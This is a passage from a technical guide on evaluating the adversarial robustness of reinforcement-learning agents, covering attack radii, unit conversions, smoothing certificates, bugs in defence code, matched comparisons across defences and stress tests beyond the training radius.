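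The Robust Sarsa attack has another ε, used in the penalty applied while the attack learns its estimate of the return. In the *SA DDPG* code by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, `action_eps_scheduler` controls this ε, while `eps` under `attack_params` sets the size of the observation perturbation. They suggest trying six values of `action_eps_scheduler`, from 0.02 to 0.3, and keeping the most damaging result. All six attacks have the same observation radius, so a reader who mistook 0.3 for the radius would wrongly judge that attack to be far outside the threat model.

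In the same code, each agent has a configuration file that holds both its training settings and the radius of the attack to run against it. Two agents can therefore be attacked with different radii even when the commands look the same. Command-line options can also override the file, so the file alone is weak evidence of the settings a run used.

It is easy to run an attack with the wrong ε. In the software library of Andam and colleagues, the sample configuration for the MAD attack sets ε to 0.15, the customary value for HalfCheetah, but the sample command attacks a Hopper agent without giving another value. Unless something else in the program changes the setting, anyone who copies the command will attack at twice the customary Hopper radius of 0.075. The command is only a usage example and did not produce their published results. The library saves the full configuration of each attack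 and of the agent under attack, so users can catch the error.

### Converting the units

For images, the main risk is setting ε on the wrong pixel scale, which can make it wrong by a factor of 255. A change of one grey level is ε = 1 if the program stores pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but ε = 1/255, about 0.0039, if it divides them by 255. If someone enters 0.0039 in the first program, the attacker can barely change anything and every defence will look excellent. If they enter 1 in the second, the attacker can replace the entire image. Some programs instead scale pixels to between −1 and 1, where one grey level is 2/255, so an attacker with ε = 1/255 gets only half a level.

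For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues scale the perturbation by the standard deviation of each reading. This is equivalent to perturbing normalised readings by the same ε if both use the same standard deviation.

That condition can fail when two agents are compared. A program that keeps running statistics computes them from each agent's own experience, so agents that move differently have different statistics. Suppose the forward velocity has a standard deviation of 0.8 metres per second for one Hopper agent and 1.2 for another. At ε = 0.075, the attacker can falsify the first agent's velocity by up to 0.06 metres per second and the second agent's by up to 0.09. The second agent therefore faces a larger physical error, even though each test matches its agent's training. To model a real sensor with an error of 0.06 metres per second, the tester should set the second agent's radius for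 that reading to 0.05. The tester should also freeze the statistics during the attack, or the false readings will gradually change the scale that determines their size.

Clipping can shrink the set of allowed perturbations. A black pixel has the value 0, so an attacker who must produce a valid image can only make it lighter. Many robot programs also clip normalised readings at some limit, and the sample training configuration of Andam and colleagues turns on both normalising and clipping. If the limit is 10 and a reading is 9.98, an attacker who acts before clipping can raise it by at most 0.02, whatever the radius. An attacker with the same ε who acts after clipping can raise it to 10.055, a value the agent never saw in clipped training. The entry for units should therefore state where the perturbation comes in the processing sequence.

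Many Atari agents receive the last four frames stacked together so that they can detect motion. The threat model therefore also depends on whether the attacker perturbs each frame or the whole stack. With frames of 84 × 84 pixels, a stack has 28,224 coordinates instead of 7,056. An attacker who alters each frame once, when it arrives, cannot change that alteration during the four steps the frame stays in the stack. An attacker who alters the whole stack anew at each step can show the agent four different versions of the same frame. At the same ℓ∞ radius, the stack attacker can do everything the frame attacker can and more, so a defence trained only against altered frames can face perturbations outside its training when a tester perturbs the stack. With an ℓ2 limit, the size of the perturbation also changes, because four frames that each carry a perturbation of length r make a stack perturbation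 of length 2r.

### From one step to a whole episode

The conversion from an ℓ∞ limit on each step to an ℓ2 limit on the whole episode takes two square roots. Hopper's observation has 11 readings. If the attacker moves every one of them by 0.075, the squared length of the perturbation is 11 × 0.075², and the length is

0.075 × √11 ≈ 0.249.

Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the squared lengths add up again, which gives

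0.249 × √1,000 ≈ 7.87.

An attacker who can change each of n readings by up to ε at each of T steps can produce a total perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to ε√(nT). The table gives this maximum length for the usual values of ε. MuJoCo lengths are in standard deviations, and Atari lengths are for pixel values scaled between 0 and 1.

| Environment | Coordinates | ℓ∞ radius per step | Largest ℓ2 length per step | Largest ℓ2 length over 1,000 steps |
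|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.249 | 7.87 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.206 | 6.52 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 0.618 | 19.56 |
| Atari, one frame | 7,056 | 1/255 | 0.329 | 10.42 |
| Atari, four stacked frames | 28,224 | 1/255 | 0.659 | 20.83 |

The largest total an attacker can reach is proportional to the square root of the number of steps perturbed. Attacking a quarter of the steps on Hopper therefore halves it, from 7.87 to 3.93. A Hopper episode also ends when the robot falls, so an attack that perturbs every step but brings the robot down after 250 steps has a total of at most 3.93.

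Even with these totals, the two kinds of limit aren't interchangeable. An attacker with a total of 0.4 for the episode has only about a twentieth of 7.87, but can apply all of it to one reading at one critical step, where it is more than five times the per-step radius of 0.075. A defence trained for 0.075 per step therefore covers an episode limit only up to 0.075. Conversely, a defence that covers an ℓ2 total of τ on Hopper covers an ℓ∞ radius per step only up to τ/√11,000, or about τ/105. For any total between 0.075 and 7.87, the attacker limited per step and the attacker limited per episode can each make changes that the other cannot.

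### Certificates and their radii

Limits on an attack over the whole episode matter mainly for certificates, which are proofs that the expected return stays above some figure under every attack of a given size. Policy smoothing, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2022, provides a certificate by adding random Gaussian noise to each observation. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's perturbation, the agent sees nearly the same distribution of observations with or without the attack, so its expected return cannot change much.

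Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, set out the calculation. The attacker's perturbations δₜ must satisfy √Σₜ‖δₜ‖² ≤ τ, where the norm is ℓ2 and the sum runs over the episode. Let σ be the standard deviation of the smoothing noise, and let p be the probability that the noisy agent scores at least C when nobody attacks it. Under attack, that probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ),

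where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The evaluator estimates p for many scores C by running the agent repeatedly, lowers each estimate to allow for sampling error, and adds up the results to get a lower limit on the expected return.

Consider a game with no negative scores in which a noisy agent plays 10,000 episodes and never scores below 20. At 95 per cent confidence, the allowance for sampling error leaves p at about 0.986 for a score of 20. From that score alone, the agent's certified return is about 17.7 for τ = σ, 11.7 for τ = 2σ and 4.3 for τ = 3σ. A certificate therefore gives a curve of guaranteed return against radius. Anyone who quotes a single certified radius also needs to state the return it guarantees, since this agent's radius is about 2.2σ for a return of 10 and σ for a return of 17.7.

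CAMP is a training method that tries to raise this curve. Wang and colleagues add a term to deep Q-learning that enlarges a differentiable stand-in for the certified radius, and they report up to twice the certified return of the baselines. CAMP fixes a noise level σ during training, rather than a training radius like RADIAL's, and Wang and colleagues recommend using the same σ at test time to avoid losing return. A row for a smoothed defence should therefore list σ alongside the claimed radius and return.

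Covering the usual Hopper attacker in this way would take so much noise that the agent could hardly use its readings. That attacker's total perturbation can reach 7.87, so even τ = σ requires noise with a standard deviation nearly eight times that of the readings. With a more reasonable σ of 0.5, a certificate for τ = 0.5 covers attacks on all readings at all steps only up to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0048. A small certified radius is not directly comparable with an empirical defence's 0.075, because the two figures describe different attackers.

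The return measured under an attack is an upper estimate of the worst-case return, while a certified return is a lower limit. An agent with a certified return of 12 may therefore have a higher worst case than one that earned 15 under some attack of the same size. The certificate also holds only if the agent keeps its noise, even though removing the noise usually improves the clean return.

### When the code differs from the paper

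The code that produced a tested agent can differ from the method described in the paper. Andam and colleagues reimplemented five earlier defences and report several such differences, one of which directly concerns the training radius.

WocaR trains its worst-case critic, Q̲, on the most harmful action that an attacker could induce at the next state. Andam and colleagues report that the original code computed the set of inducible actions with a fixed radius of 0.01 in every environment, instead of the configured ε. The customary test radii are 5 to 15 times as large, at 0.05 on Walker2d, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.15 on HalfCheetah.

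The fault enters the training loss through the critic's targets. Suppose a perturbation of 0.01 can move a Hopper agent's action by up to 0.04, the effect grows in proportion to the radius, and the predicted return falls by 100 for each unit of error in the action. With a radius of 0.01, the minimum in the target is 4 below the undisturbed value, whereas at 0.075 it should be 30 below. The critic would learn that attacks do little harm, so the part of the policy loss that relies on it would give the agent little reason to avoid dangerous states.

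WocaR's penalty on policy changes has its own radius, separate from the critic's. If the penalty followed the configured value, a Hopper agent from the original code was trained with a radius of 0.075 for the penalty and 0.01 for the critic, and the table should show both. An attack at 0.075 still tests a claim of robustness at 0.075, but a collapse in performance would be weak evidence against the published method, because the original code did not use that radius for both terms. Andam and colleagues also found that the code omitted the weights that make the penalty heavier in critical states. Their version includes the weights and ties the inducible actions to the ε schedule, so "WocaR" in their comparison is a different defence from "WocaR" in results that rely on the original code.

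The other fault affects the search inside the SA penalty. This search uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient ascent that needs added noise to leave its starting point, where the gradient is zero. According to Andam and colleagues, the original SA code scales the noise incorrectly. Early in training, when the scheduled radius is small, the steps become very small and the search behaves almost like plain gradient ascent from that point.

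For example, suppose a policy's mean action changes by 2 for each unit of change in a single reading, with an action variance of 0.25. The divergence at distance d from the true reading is then 8d², and its gradient is 16d. Suppose also that the scheduled radius has reached 0.0075 and the search takes ten steps of size 0.00075. If noise initially moves the search 0.0001 from the true reading and has no further effect, each step increases the distance by 1.2 per cent. The search ends at a distance of about 0.00011, but the divergence is largest at the edge of the ball, at 0.0075, so the computed penalty is more than 4,000 times too small.

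The SA penalty can be close to zero for a policy that is in fact very sensitive, but the ordinary PPO loss and the radius in the configuration file are unaffected. The entry for the radius can therefore stay, with a note that the early part of the schedule may have had little effect. Andam and colleagues plotted the SGLD estimates during a training run and found them far below those from convex relaxation. Part of that gap may be harmless, because convex relaxation gives an upper limit that can be well above the true maximum.

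The WocaR code extends the ATLA code, which extends the SA code, and Andam and colleagues report that the later codebases inherited the SGLD fault. The fault can affect only runs that used SGLD, not those that computed the SA penalty by convex relaxation, so the solver belongs in the notes for any defence that includes this penalty. The solver is easy to identify in Zhang and colleagues' DDPG code because the SGLD configurations have their own file names.

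Both findings rest on Andam and colleagues' reading of the code, and their own method competes with the defences they examined, so it is worth checking the code before relying on either finding. For WocaR, the relevant lines pass a radius to the bound calculation for the critic's next action. For SGLD, they add noise inside the search loop.

Some differences between a paper and its code do not matter. Andam and colleagues note that RADIAL's code used a longer formula for the PPO loss than its paper did. The paper uses one worst-case probability ratio, which is the new probability of an action divided by the old one. The code takes the smallest of six terms, built from the lower limit, the upper limit and the clean value of that ratio, each with and without clipping. For a good action, the terms with the lower limit are always the smallest, and for a bad action, the terms with the upper limit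 are. The paper's formula uses these same terms, so the two losses are equal as long as both versions compute the same limits and the clean ratio lies between them.

### A completed table

The table below describes a comparison on Hopper with two defences and two attacks. All radii are in standard deviations of the readings, and episodes last up to 1,000 steps. The SA agent and the SA-RL attack use the usual radius. The smoothed agent and the PGD attack are invented examples that illustrate limits on the whole episode.

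| | Changes | Norm and radius | Limit applies to | Steps attacked | Knowledge and goal | Link between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence:** SA regularisation, convex relaxation | Observation | ℓ∞, 0.075 | Each step | All | Knows the policy; any goal | None |
| **Defence:** smoothed policy, σ = 0.5 | Observation | ℓ2, 0.5 | Whole episode | Any | Knows the policy; lowest return | Shared total |
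| **Attack:** SA-RL | Observation | ℓ∞, 0.075 | Each step | All | Can run the agent; lowest return | None |
| **Attack:** PGD at chosen moments | Observation | ℓ2, 0.4 | Whole episode | Attacker's choice | Knows the policy; changes the preferred action | Shared total |

| | SA-RL | PGD at chosen moments |
|---|---|---|
| SA regularisation | Matched | Outside |
| Smoothed policy | Outside | Inside |

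SA-RL can use the same perturbations that the SA agent was trained against, and it can't access the network's gradients, which only makes the attacker's task harder. Its total perturbation can reach 7.87, far beyond the 0.5 that the smoothed agent's certificate covers. The PGD attack, with a total of 0.4, stays within that certificate, but it falls outside the SA agent's training because it can move one reading by 0.4 at a single step.

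An attack that changed the friction of the floor would be outside both defences' threat models at any size, because neither defence was trained against that kind of change. For the two observation attacks, reducing the radius is enough to bring them inside both threat models. PGD is inside both with an episode total of 0.075, and SA-RL is inside both at 0.0047 per step. At those sizes, a large loss of return would be a robustness failure for either agent.

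## Running the matched comparison: radius, attacks and score

Returns under attack are directly comparable when every attack stays within every defence's threat model. This is often impossible with published agents because their designers chose different training radii, as with the Walker2d agents trained at 0.05 and 0.075. Whoever runs the comparison then has to choose a radius, find attacks strong enough to test the agents at that radius, and choose a score to rank them by, and each of these choices can change which agent ranks first.

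### Choosing a radius

Suppose one team trains an Atari agent, A, at a radius of 1/255, and another team uses a different method to train agent B at 3/255. The returns below are invented, and for now we treat them as exact worst-case returns.

| Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained at 1/255 | 100 | 95 | 40 | 10 |
| B, trained at 3/255 | 92 | 90 | 85 | 45 |

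The easiest option is to compare the agents only at the smallest training radius, 1/255, where A scores 95 and B scores 90. This requires no retraining, and a collapse by either agent would be a robustness failure. However, B's designers may have given up some clean return for protection up to 3/255, and this test doesn't measure protection beyond 1/255. The comparison also needs an undefended agent as a control.

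A scores 95 and B scores 85 when each agent is tested at its own training radius. Both keep more than 90 per cent of their clean return, which supports both teams' claims, but we can't rank the agents by these scores because B faced a stronger attacker.

Retraining every method at the same radius gives the most direct comparison. The tester can base the radius on the intended use, such as the largest error a sensor is likely to make. Changing ε in the configuration files is not enough, because other settings depend on it. In the earlier example, the policy's divergence at distance d from the true reading is 8d², so SA regularisation gives it a penalty of 0.02 at a radius of 0.05 and 0.08 at a radius of 0.1. If the weight κ was tuned at the smaller radius, the weighted penalty is four times as large at the larger one. Each method therefore needs a new search over its settings, with a similar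 number of trials.

Some methods may fail to learn because the common radius is too large for them. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains that overly strong attacks during training can make a task effectively unsolvable and leave the agent with no useful signal. Before counting such a failure against a method, the tester should rule out simpler causes, such as a schedule that raises ε too fast.

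It is also unclear what equal training means. Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps, but on HalfCheetah this took about 4.6 hours for the version of ATLA that trains against PA-AD and about 2.2 hours for SA regularisation. The step limit also affected which methods appeared in the results, because they left out ACoE, a recent method that had not converged after 2 million steps.

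The most informative option is a full grid, in which each method trains at several radii and every resulting agent faces attacks at several radii. Suppose each team also trains at the other's radius. The new rows are also invented, and bold marks results for attacks at or below the training radius.

| Method and training radius | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A at 1/255 | 100 | **95** | 40 | 10 |
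| Method B at 1/255 | 99 | **96** | 42 | 12 |
| Method A at 3/255 | 91 | **89** | **86** | 47 |
| Method B at 3/255 | 92 | **90** | **85** | 45 |

At equal training radii, the methods never differ by more than two points. The 45-point gap between the original agents at 3/255 came almost entirely from their different training radii, and testing only those two agents could not have shown this.

The drawback of learned attackers is that they need new training for each agent and preferably for each radius. Some of this work can be reused, because an attack found at 1/255 is also allowed at 3/255, so the return reported at 3/255 should be the lowest found at that radius or any smaller one.

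If a full grid takes too much compute, the choice of radius should depend on the purpose of the comparison. Retraining the agents at one radius is better for judging methods. Finished agents are better compared at the radius expected in use, even if one of them wasn't trained for it. If retraining is impossible and no particular use is planned, the smallest shared radius is a reasonable fallback.

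### How an average over radii picks the winner

Many comparisons combine the returns at several radii into one score. With the original agents A and B, the winner depends on which radii go into the average.

| Radii averaged | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1/255 | 97.5 | 91.0 |
| 0, 1/255 and 3/255 | 78.3 | 89.0 |
| 0, 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255 | 61.3 | 78.0 |

A wins the first average and B wins the other two, which include radii that A was not trained for. The comparison of areas under the return-versus-radius curves also depends on the range of radii. If straight lines join the points, the curves cross at 1.2/255, and A has the larger area only if the range ends before about 1.95/255. Someone who chooses the range after seeing the curves can therefore determine which defence wins.

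The score in *RoAd-RL* is an area of this kind, divided by the clean baseline. The benchmark's five radii are unevenly spaced, so they have unequal weights in the score. Joining the points with straight lines gives the following weights.

| Radius | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 25% |

For a defence trained at 0.01, 65 per cent of the score would come from stress observations.

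Dividing by the clean result can also reverse a ranking. Over the range from 0 to 1/255, A's average height of 97.5 divided by its clean return of 100 gives 0.975, while B's 91 divided by 92 gives 0.989. B therefore ranks higher, even though A earns more at every radius in the range. The ratio measures how much of its clean return an agent keeps under attack, and an agent with a low clean return may have little return to lose.

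Comparing the filters in *RoAd-RL* avoids this problem when they are applied to the same trained agent, because they share its baseline. Comparisons between agents are less reliable. On LunarLander, an undefended PPO agent scores between 1.28 and 1.47 under the three attacks, so its return is higher under attack. *RoAd-RL* warns against reading this as robustness, since the agent played badly even without attacks. A chance gain of 8 points raises the ratio to 1.4 if the clean return is 20, but to only 1.03 if it is 270.

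On the benchmark's driving task, another PPO agent has a score ratio of exactly 1.000 under every attack and every filter. We would expect this from an agent that takes the same action whatever it observes, so a perfect ratio is a reason to check the agent's behaviour.

The library also limits attacks in different norms, using ℓ∞ for agents with discrete actions and ℓ2 for agents with continuous ones. LunarLander has eight readings, so at the same ε an ℓ∞ attacker can make a perturbation up to √8 (about 2.8) times as long as an ℓ2 attacker can.

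For a matched comparison, the range of evaluation radii should end at the smallest training radius among the agents. The score should use returns instead of ratios, with the clean return in a separate column.

### How selection leaks the evaluation radius

A training run produces many versions of an agent, and researchers must choose one to keep. If they choose based on results under attack, the attack radius they use for selection also affects which agent they end up with.

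In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without blocking one another. Each robot sees a 5 × 5 window around itself, and all four use the same network. Ahmed uses separate symbols for the training and evaluation radii and sets the training radius to 0.15.

At regular intervals during training, Ahmed attacked the current network with PGD and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Each attack ran at radii of 0.10 and 0.20, and Ahmed kept the network with the highest success rate averaged over the four combinations of attack and radius. The final test also used both attacks and included the 0.20 radius.

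Ahmed had kept this network partly because it did well against attacks at 0.20, so a high success rate there doesn't by itself show that the protection extends beyond the training radius of 0.15. For example, an early version of a network might succeed 95 per cent of the time at 0.10 and 60 per cent at 0.20, while a later version succeeds 90 and 80 per cent of the time. Selecting on the result at 0.10 alone would keep the early version, while selecting on the average of the two would keep the later one. That choice changes the result at 0.20 by 20 points, even though the training radius is the same.

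Ahmed used separate sets of maps for training, selection and testing, but this removes only part of the problem. Each selection score comes from eight episodes for each combination, or 128 journeys. Even if these were independent, the score of a network with a true success rate of 80 per cent would have a standard error of 3.5 points, and the best of ten equally good networks would score about 5 points too high by luck. Testing on new maps corrects for this luck, but the selected network keeps any advantage it has against the attacks and radii used to choose it.

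Selecting for robustness is a sensible part of a defence. Ahmed found that choosing a network by its success without attack usually returned an early, fragile one, while choosing by success under attack returned a later one that did much better in the worst case. In the final test, the undefended network succeeded 95.8 per cent of the time without attack and 2.5 per cent in its worst attacked setting, compared with 96.7 and 59.2 per cent for the first defended network. Because the defence includes selection under attack, the gain reflects the combined effect of training and selection.

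In a fair comparison, the tester applies the same selection rule to every method, at radii no larger than the training radius, and lists those radii in the defence's row. The final test should include attacks not used for selection. With a full grid, the tester should not pick each method's best training radius from the final results, because that uses the test for selection.

### Why a matched radius is not enough

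Even at the right radius, a defence can look robust because the attack was weak. Ahmed also ran PGD from five random starting points and kept the lowest success rate. At a radius of 0.20, the undefended network succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time under this attack, although Ahmed's introduction reports 2.5 per cent under a single FGSM step at that radius. PGD can reach any perturbation that FGSM can produce, so its search must have missed far more damaging ones. The two defended networks' success rates of 79.2 and 82.5 per cent under the same PGD attack are therefore weak evidence that they are robust.

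Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can expose a weak attack:

- An attack with many steps should do more damage than one with a single step.
- Damage should grow with the radius, and at a very large radius performance should fall to the level of guessing.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference.
- Random noise should do less damage than an attack that uses the network's gradients.
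- An attack without access to gradients should not beat one that has it. If it does, the defence has probably made the gradients misleading without removing the harmful perturbations.

The first check raises doubts about one result in *RoAd-RL*. The undefended DQN agent on LunarLander scores 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD, so FGSM did more damage with a single step. *RoAd-RL* attributes this to one step being enough to push the observation across a decision boundary. The step size could also explain the gap, because the library's PGD takes ten steps of ε/10 by default. When PGD starts from the true observation, a reading reaches the edge of the ε-ball only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. If two steps go the other way, the reading ends 0.6ε from its true value.

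In reinforcement learning, an attack can fail this check without being faulty, because the perturbation that changes the action most may not lower the return most. The tester should still try other step sizes and starting points before trusting the result.

An attack must also account for the whole defence. Carlini and colleagues call such attacks adaptive and consider tests without them of very limited use. In *RoAd-RL*, the attack receives the observation, the policy and the radius, and the filter then acts on the result, so the attack targets the agent without its filter.

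One of these filters, which averages the last three observations, raised a LunarLander agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. If an attacker shifts a reading by +ε, −ε and +ε on successive steps, the average moves by only ε/3. An attacker who knows about the filter can shift the reading by +ε every time, which moves the average by the full ε. The reported gain may therefore shrink or disappear under an adaptive attack at the same radius.

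The main difficulty with learned attackers is training them well. Sun and colleagues call an attack's formulation optimal if every perfect solution to its objective is a strongest possible attacker. SA-RL and PA-AD both meet this condition, and the step-by-step attacks they examined do not. But the condition applies only to the objective, and training may stop far short of a perfect solution. With a poor learning rate, for example, SA-RL can end up weaker than a simple attack.

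Published default attack settings are a poor guide because researchers chose them against earlier defences. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has two possible settings. The first cuts defence P to a return of 1,000 and defence Q to 3,200, while the second cuts P to 3,000 and Q to 900. A tester who tunes the attack on P and reuses that setting on Q will rank Q first, with 3,200 against 1,000. Tuning the attack on each defence separately puts P first, with 1,000 against 900.

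### A test with 2,328 attackers for each agent

To measure how much this matters in practice, Andam and colleagues trained six defences with PPO, using the same radius for all six within each of three environments. Five were existing methods: SA regularisation, RADIAL, WocaR and two versions of ATLA, one trained against SA-RL (SA-ATLA) and one against PA-AD (PA-ATLA). The sixth was their own method, Advis, which reweights episodes collected without an attacker to estimate the return under the worst action probabilities an attacker could cause. It trains the policy to improve that estimate or keep it close to the clean return.

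Each agent faced 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers. These came from 776 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, with three random seeds for each. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200 attackers. Every attack ran for 1,000 episodes.

The table gives the results for HalfCheetah at a radius of 0.15. Each attack column shows the lowest return that any attacker of that type achieved.

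| Defence | Clean return | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 | −89 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 | 343 |
| SA regularisation | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 | 3,796 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | 4,111 | 4,111 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 | 1,934 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 | 4,028 |

WocaR has the highest clean return and the lowest return under attack. SA regularisation keeps 77 per cent of its clean return under attack, and RADIAL, which has the lowest clean return, keeps more than 99 per cent. Advis has the highest return under attack, but it is only 83 points ahead of RADIAL. Their standard deviations are 729 and 533, and each method had only three training seeds, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

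No single attack was the strongest against every defence. Robust Sarsa was strongest against SA regularisation and RADIAL, SA-RL against WocaR and both versions of ATLA, and PA-AD against Advis. SA-ATLA's return under Robust Sarsa was almost three times its lowest return, so testing with Robust Sarsa alone would have overstated its robustness.

The best settings for a single type of attack also differed from one defence to another. Andam and colleagues ran 432 PA-AD attackers, each with different settings, and selected the strongest 5 per cent (about 22) against each defence. They compared these groups using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings two groups share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two groups of 22 that share six settings have a similarity of 6/38, or about 0.16. Similarities were low across the six defences, so a setting that works well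 against one defence is a poor guide to what will work against another.

### Minimum, mean or tail average

Testing against thousands of attackers gives each agent thousands of returns, and the way a tester summarises them can change the ranking. Andam and colleagues illustrate this with five agents and 432 PA-AD attacks. The agent they consider most robust never suffers a catastrophic loss, but the mean and the median rank another agent first, even though it suffers catastrophic losses under a few attacks.

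The recommended score is either the agent's minimum return across all attackers or its mean return against the few most damaging ones. The second is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level α, it averages over the most damaging fraction α of attackers, so α = 0.01 covers about 23 of 2,328.

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis leads at every level from 0.01 to 0.10. On Walker2d, it leads SA regularisation only up to about 0.02, or the worst 47 attackers, and SA regularisation leads beyond that. The lowest Walker2d returns are 2,155 for Advis and 401 for SA regularisation, although SA regularisation's clean return is about 1,500 higher than Advis's. A few attackers damage SA regularisation severely, but most damage it less than they damage Advis.

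Andam and colleagues suggest choosing α according to how much rare failures matter in the application. The minimum is the right measure for a claim of robustness to every attacker within a radius, because one successful attacker disproves the claim. The mean also depends on which settings the tester includes. If two attackers leave an agent with scores of 500 and 3,500, the mean is 2,000. Adding eight ineffective attackers that also leave it with 3,500 raises the mean to 3,200, although the agent is no more robust. CVaR has this problem to a lesser degree, so it is comparable only between agents tested with the same attackers.

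The minimum average return can only fall as the tester adds attackers, so every defence should face the same number. The minimum also tends to pick out attackers that were lucky. Suppose 2,328 attackers are equally strong and the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1,000. With 1,000 episodes for each attacker, the lowest average will be roughly 110 points below the true value. Rerunning the attacker with the lowest average on new episodes corrects this bias.

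How episode scores are averaged within each attack also matters. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes. If an attack makes a robot fall and score 0 in a fifth of its episodes, and the robot scores 4,000 in the rest, the ordinary mean is 3,200 but the interquartile mean is 4,000. Worst-case return is an expected value, so a matched comparison should report the ordinary mean too.

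### Cost and limits

Testing the six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, or more than five days on a 64-core machine. This excludes training the defences and the extra tests used to choose which agents to report. In their paper on constrained training, Andam and colleagues report 1,382 CPU-hours for a single method in one environment, made up of 935 for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for Robust Sarsa.

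At that rate, a full grid soon takes a lot of compute. With three training radii and tests at the same three radii, six combinations have an evaluation radius no larger than the training radius. Testing one method on those six would take as much compute as testing six methods at one radius.

Sampling attacker settings at random may reduce the computation needed. Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings for Robust Sarsa against their PA-ATLA agents, compared with 144 in the full grid. None of the random searches found a stronger attack than the grid, but the larger ones came close. The comparison covered only one attack and one defence, so it supports using random search to screen agents more than to replace the final test.

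The researchers wrote their own versions of the five earlier defences, correcting faults they had found in the original code, so the results don't carry over directly to previously published agents. All the policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, trained for 2 million steps, and larger networks or longer training could change the rankings.

The researchers were also testing their own method, Advis. They trained it with five parallel copies of the environment and the other methods with two, which gave Advis larger batches. For every method, they chose the final agent by its results against the full set of attackers and then reported those same results. Attackers not used to choose the agents might do more damage. Choosing agents with half of the attacker settings and comparing them on the other half would reduce this bias.

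The most important limit concerns WocaR, because Andam and colleagues tested each method alone, without the SA penalty that earlier work had often added. In their paper on constrained training, they tested WocaR with that penalty, using the same radii and number of attackers. Its lowest return rose from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. With the penalty, WocaR scored higher than Advis on both tasks, and Advis kept its lead only on Hopper.

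## Running and reading stress tests beyond the training radius

A matched comparison stops at the smallest training radius, but the errors an agent faces in use may be larger. Suppose a company trains a walking robot for sensor errors of up to 0.05 and later finds that the sensors drift by 0.07. Retraining takes time, and meanwhile the company needs to know how the robot behaves at errors between 0.05 and 0.07. It can find out with a stress test, which attacks the agent at radii beyond its training radius.

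### Where the return falls, and how fast

The most useful figure for the company is the failure radius, the smallest radius ε at which the agent's worst-case return V(ε) falls below a minimum acceptable return c, which the company chooses. Carlini and colleagues list a similar measure for image classifiers, the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The margin is the failure radius minus the training radius. Any real attack gives only an upper estimate of V, so the measured margin is likely to be too large.

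The shape of the decline also matters. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) attacked undefended PPO agents and three kinds of defended agent at radii up to 0.20. The table shows their Hopper results under PA-AD. The returns are discounted (γ = 0.99), so they are much smaller than the undiscounted totals of about 3,000 that Hopper agents usually earn.

| Radius | Undefended PPO | SA regularisation | ATLA | WocaR |
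|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 269 | 256 | 258 | 268 |
| 0.05 | 217 | 256 | 240 | 267 |
| 0.10 | 107 | 260 | 179 | 257 |
| 0.15 | 100 | 256 | 155 | 242 |
| 0.20 | 71 | 228 | 121 | 116 |

Chen and colleagues built on the official code for each defence but do not state the training radii. If the defended agents were trained at the usual Hopper radius of 0.075, the last three rows are stress tests.

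ATLA declines steadily, whereas WocaR keeps 90 per cent of its clean return at a radius of 0.15 but only 43 per cent at 0.20. A slightly larger sensor error than expected reduces return a little when the decline is gradual, but can remove most of it near a sudden drop. A test at 0.20 alone would not have shown this difference, because the two defences score within five points of each other at that radius.

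The drop for WocaR lies between 0.15 and 0.20, and the tester can locate it more precisely by halving the interval. Testing at 0.175 and then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the drop narrows the interval to a width of 0.0125. The tester can train fewer attackers by starting with widely spaced radii and adding more only where the return changes quickly.

An average can also make a sudden failure look gradual. Suppose a robot earns 4,000 if it stays upright and 400 if it falls early. If it falls in 10, 40 and 70 per cent of episodes at three successive radii, its mean return is 3,640, then 2,560, then 1,480. The mean falls steadily, although no episode ends with a moderate loss. Reporting the share of episodes below c alongside the mean avoids this problem.

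Discounting can hide failures that come late in an episode, because at γ = 0.99 a reward at step 300 counts for about 5 per cent as much as one at the start. In another Hopper experiment by Chen and colleagues, PA-AD reduced the discounted return of agents with SA regularisation by 12 per cent but their total reward by 63 per cent, from 3,203 to 1,198. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that discounting gives later rewards too little weight. Total reward is the better measure for an owner who needs the robot to walk for the whole episode.

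### Checking that the attack works

If the return barely falls as the radius grows, either the agent is robust or the attack is weak. Chen and colleagues' Walker2d results for WocaR show a clear case of a weak attack. Their Critic attack uses PGD to search for the observation that the agent's own value network rates lowest. The agents' return was 288 without an attack, and 290, 292, 295 and 298 under the Critic attack as the radius rose from 0.05 to 0.20. Under the PA-AD attack, the returns at the same radii were 285, 246, 153 and 149.

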